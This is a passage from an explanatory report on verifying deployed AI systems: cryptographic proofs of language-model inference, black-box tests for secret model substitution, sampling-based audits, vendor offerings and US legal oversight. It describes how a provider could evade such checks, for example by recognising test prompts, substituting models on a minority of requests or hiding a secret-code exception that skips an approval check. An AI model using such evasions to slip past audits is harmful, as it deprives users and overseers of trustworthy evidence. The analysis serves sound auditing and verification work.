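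Proving a small image classifier's inference is fairly quick. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes a figure of 2.2 seconds per image on a single processor core, from a paper that doesn't describe its experimental set-up. For language models, the amount of proving work depends on the number of parameters (the model's weights) and tokens (the pieces of words it reads and writes). *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures an older system, zkLLM.

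Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover that runs on one graphics processor (GPU). *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces FlashProve, which is open source.

| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (images) | 15 million | One small image | 2.2 s, one processor core |
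| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 s, 32 processor threads |
| Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one GPU |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 401 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 221 s, one GPU |

The last figure follows from the speed Solberg gives for FlashProve, about 111 tokens per second. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proof takes less computation than the model's size suggests.

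A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and a 24-thread processor can check it in about 17 seconds, according to 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The same article reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to produce a 93.6 GB proof for the same model and 17.7 hours to check it. The two tests used different hardware and tasks, but the improvement is too large for those differences to fully explain.

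Proofs still add a large overhead to running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents and is 135 MiB, too large to send with every refund but manageable for an auditor.

An auditor needs proofs of only a random sample of conversations. Each evening, the shop could commit to all of that day's conversations, and the auditor could then choose which ones it must prove. As in the search for outdated servers, 459 random choices would have a 99% chance of catching a wrong model that wrote 1% of the replies. At Sable's price, those proofs would cost about $29. Because the shop would commit before the auditor chose, it couldn't behave well only on the chosen conversations, but it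 could leave some conversations out of the commitment.

### What a proof of the model leaves out

Rounding makes an ordinary language model's results hard to repeat exactly, so Sable and FlashProve prove the computations of a version that uses only whole numbers. The operator has to serve that version too. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Even so, I would repeat any safety tests on the version the operator serves.

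The two systems also cover different parts of a reply. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. An optional mode checks every token, but to a looser standard, and it accepts a reply that the operator has cut short. Sable proves the whole reply, including random sampling and where the reply ends. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

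Neither proof shows that a separate guardrail checked the reply. The operator would have to include the guardrail in the calculation it proves, or prove the guardrail separately. The shop's refund rule is just a few comparisons, so proving it should take far less computation than proving a language model.

Some systems reduce the computation needed by proving only random parts of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a method that works with ordinary decimal arithmetic. By default, it takes 315 samples in three groups of 105, two for different kinds of calculation errors and one for errors in how the model chose its tokens. If half the items in a group are wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss them is 2^−105. Even a provider that could try 2^64 times would have at most a 2^−41 chance of avoiding detection.

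This calculation assumes that at least half the items are wrong. A provider that replaces just under half of the tokens in every reply falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and costs about 6.6 times as much. That may be enough to detect a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not to protect a refund decision, where changing one word from "deny" to "allow" pays out the money. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

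### Testing the system from outside

An outsider can send test prompts without any help from the operator. Cai and colleagues studied whether such tests can reveal a provider that secretly replaces an advertised model with a cheaper one. Many tests can distinguish unrelated models, but a quantized model, which stores the same weights less precisely to save money, is much harder to detect:

- **Writing style.** Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version identified the quantized model about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same method on different models.
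- **Asking the model.** Models often gave their family name but rarely their size or whether they were quantized. A system prompt could also tell a model to claim another identity.
- **Standard tests.** Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.
- **Comparing many replies.** A statistical test could detect some quantized models, but not when the provider used the quantized version for only 20% of requests. The test then raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.
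- **Exact comparison.** The researchers sent 100 prompts to several services and told them always to pick the most probable token. The replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models, so this test would accuse honest providers.

The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens provide stronger evidence, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, and the provider has to reveal the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers in the study didn't reveal them. A provider can also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model.

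More recent tests check for partial substitution, in which a service sends some requests to a different model from the one it claims to use. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, services that pass users' requests to other companies' models. It compares their replies with reference fingerprints of 16 models to estimate the share of requests affected.

A provider can also change a system without changing the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that tests designed to tell models apart often miss such changes. One earlier test uses eight prompts to identify a model among 42 versions with over 95% accuracy, but this doesn't show that it would detect a new setting. A laxer filter or a different system prompt could weaken the safeguards while the model stays the same.

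*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts and looks for changes in the replies. The monitor can show that something has changed, but the auditor still has to find out whether the change affects a safeguard. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives an example of ambiguous evidence. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its system, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

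Public documents may not be enough to verify a system's safeguards either. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

### Why matching answers aren't enough

However many prompts an auditor tests, an operator could build a system that follows the declared policy on those prompts and departs from it on all others. Its test results would be identical to those of a system that always follows the policy, so the auditor needs some reason to believe that the system also follows it on untested prompts.

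Random sampling can give an auditor an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. If the auditor draws n prompts at random from real requests, the operator can't recognize them, and every answer is correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of wrong answers is below about 3/n. For 300 prompts, that is 1%, so a system that handles 10,000 requests a day could still give almost 100 wrong answers every day.

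Random sampling works less well for safeguards, because the requests that matter may be rare. If one request in 10,000 seeks a forbidden refund, 300 random requests have only about a 3% chance of including one. The auditor can write such requests, but then the sample is no longer random, and the operator may recognize them more easily as tests.

Random testing is unlikely to find a hidden exception. Suppose an employee adds a rule that skips the approval check whenever a message contains a secret code of 12 random letters. There are about 95 million billion possible codes, so an auditor has almost no chance of guessing it. But a measurement of the policy file would reveal the change.

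Tests are much better at disproving a claim than at proving one. If the shop pays an auditor's test refund of $501 without approval, the auditor knows something is wrong, regardless of the shop's hashes and reports.

### What AI companies offer

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. The study draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, as it stood on May 22, 2026. Fifteen of the 20 methods already have some commercial basis, but few give outsiders independent evidence:

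| Type of evidence | What the four services offered |
|---|---|
| TEE report for a model's reply | None, although Google and Amazon rent out TEEs for other software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | None |
| Signature on a model's reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google |
| Signed results of safety tests | None |
| Filters for harmful output | All four |

The signatures let Anthropic verify, for example, that Claude wrote the earlier reasoning a developer sends back. Ansari notes that this doesn't let third parties verify where a tool call came from.

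OpenAI's moderation service works only if the developer calls it, and Google lets developers choose how strict some filters are. The shop's customers can't tell from a reply which filters the shop used or how it set them.

Some companies outside Ansari's sample offer more. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs language models in a TEE and publishes which models, software and system prompts it has approved. Meta's WhatsApp system, described earlier, also provides attestation. Ansari found no documentation of such a service at Anthropic. Bicakci and Jin et al. both cite a technical report in which the company describes a design for one, but a published design isn't evidence that customers can use the service.

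The taxonomy rates zero-knowledge proofs as still requiring research, which means roughly five to ten years away. FlashProve appeared less than two months later, so the rating now looks too pessimistic about whether such proofs can work for large models. But FlashProve is a research prototype, and its overhead is still a good reason for companies not to prove every reply.

A commercial proof can also be hard for outsiders to assess. According to noze, the launch post for a proof product called Attestable claims a specific level of security but doesn't name the proof system or include a security analysis. Buyers couldn't judge the claim without both.

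### What the law requires

A government can demand internal records that customers and researchers can't obtain. It can also punish a company for false claims about its safeguards, even if the company never published a hash or a proof.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so the law wouldn't cover the shop.

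SB 53 also forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require developers to provide attestation reports or cryptographic proofs, so an outsider may still have no direct way to check a statement. It protects certain employees who report serious risks, and they may know when a company's practice differs from its framework.

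The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether their claims concern ordinary safety or catastrophic risks. Walker (2026) reported on September 30, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies.

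The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi's report. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, so investigators can compare what the companies told the public with their internal records. Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands are part of an investigation and don't mean the FTC has found that either company broke the law.
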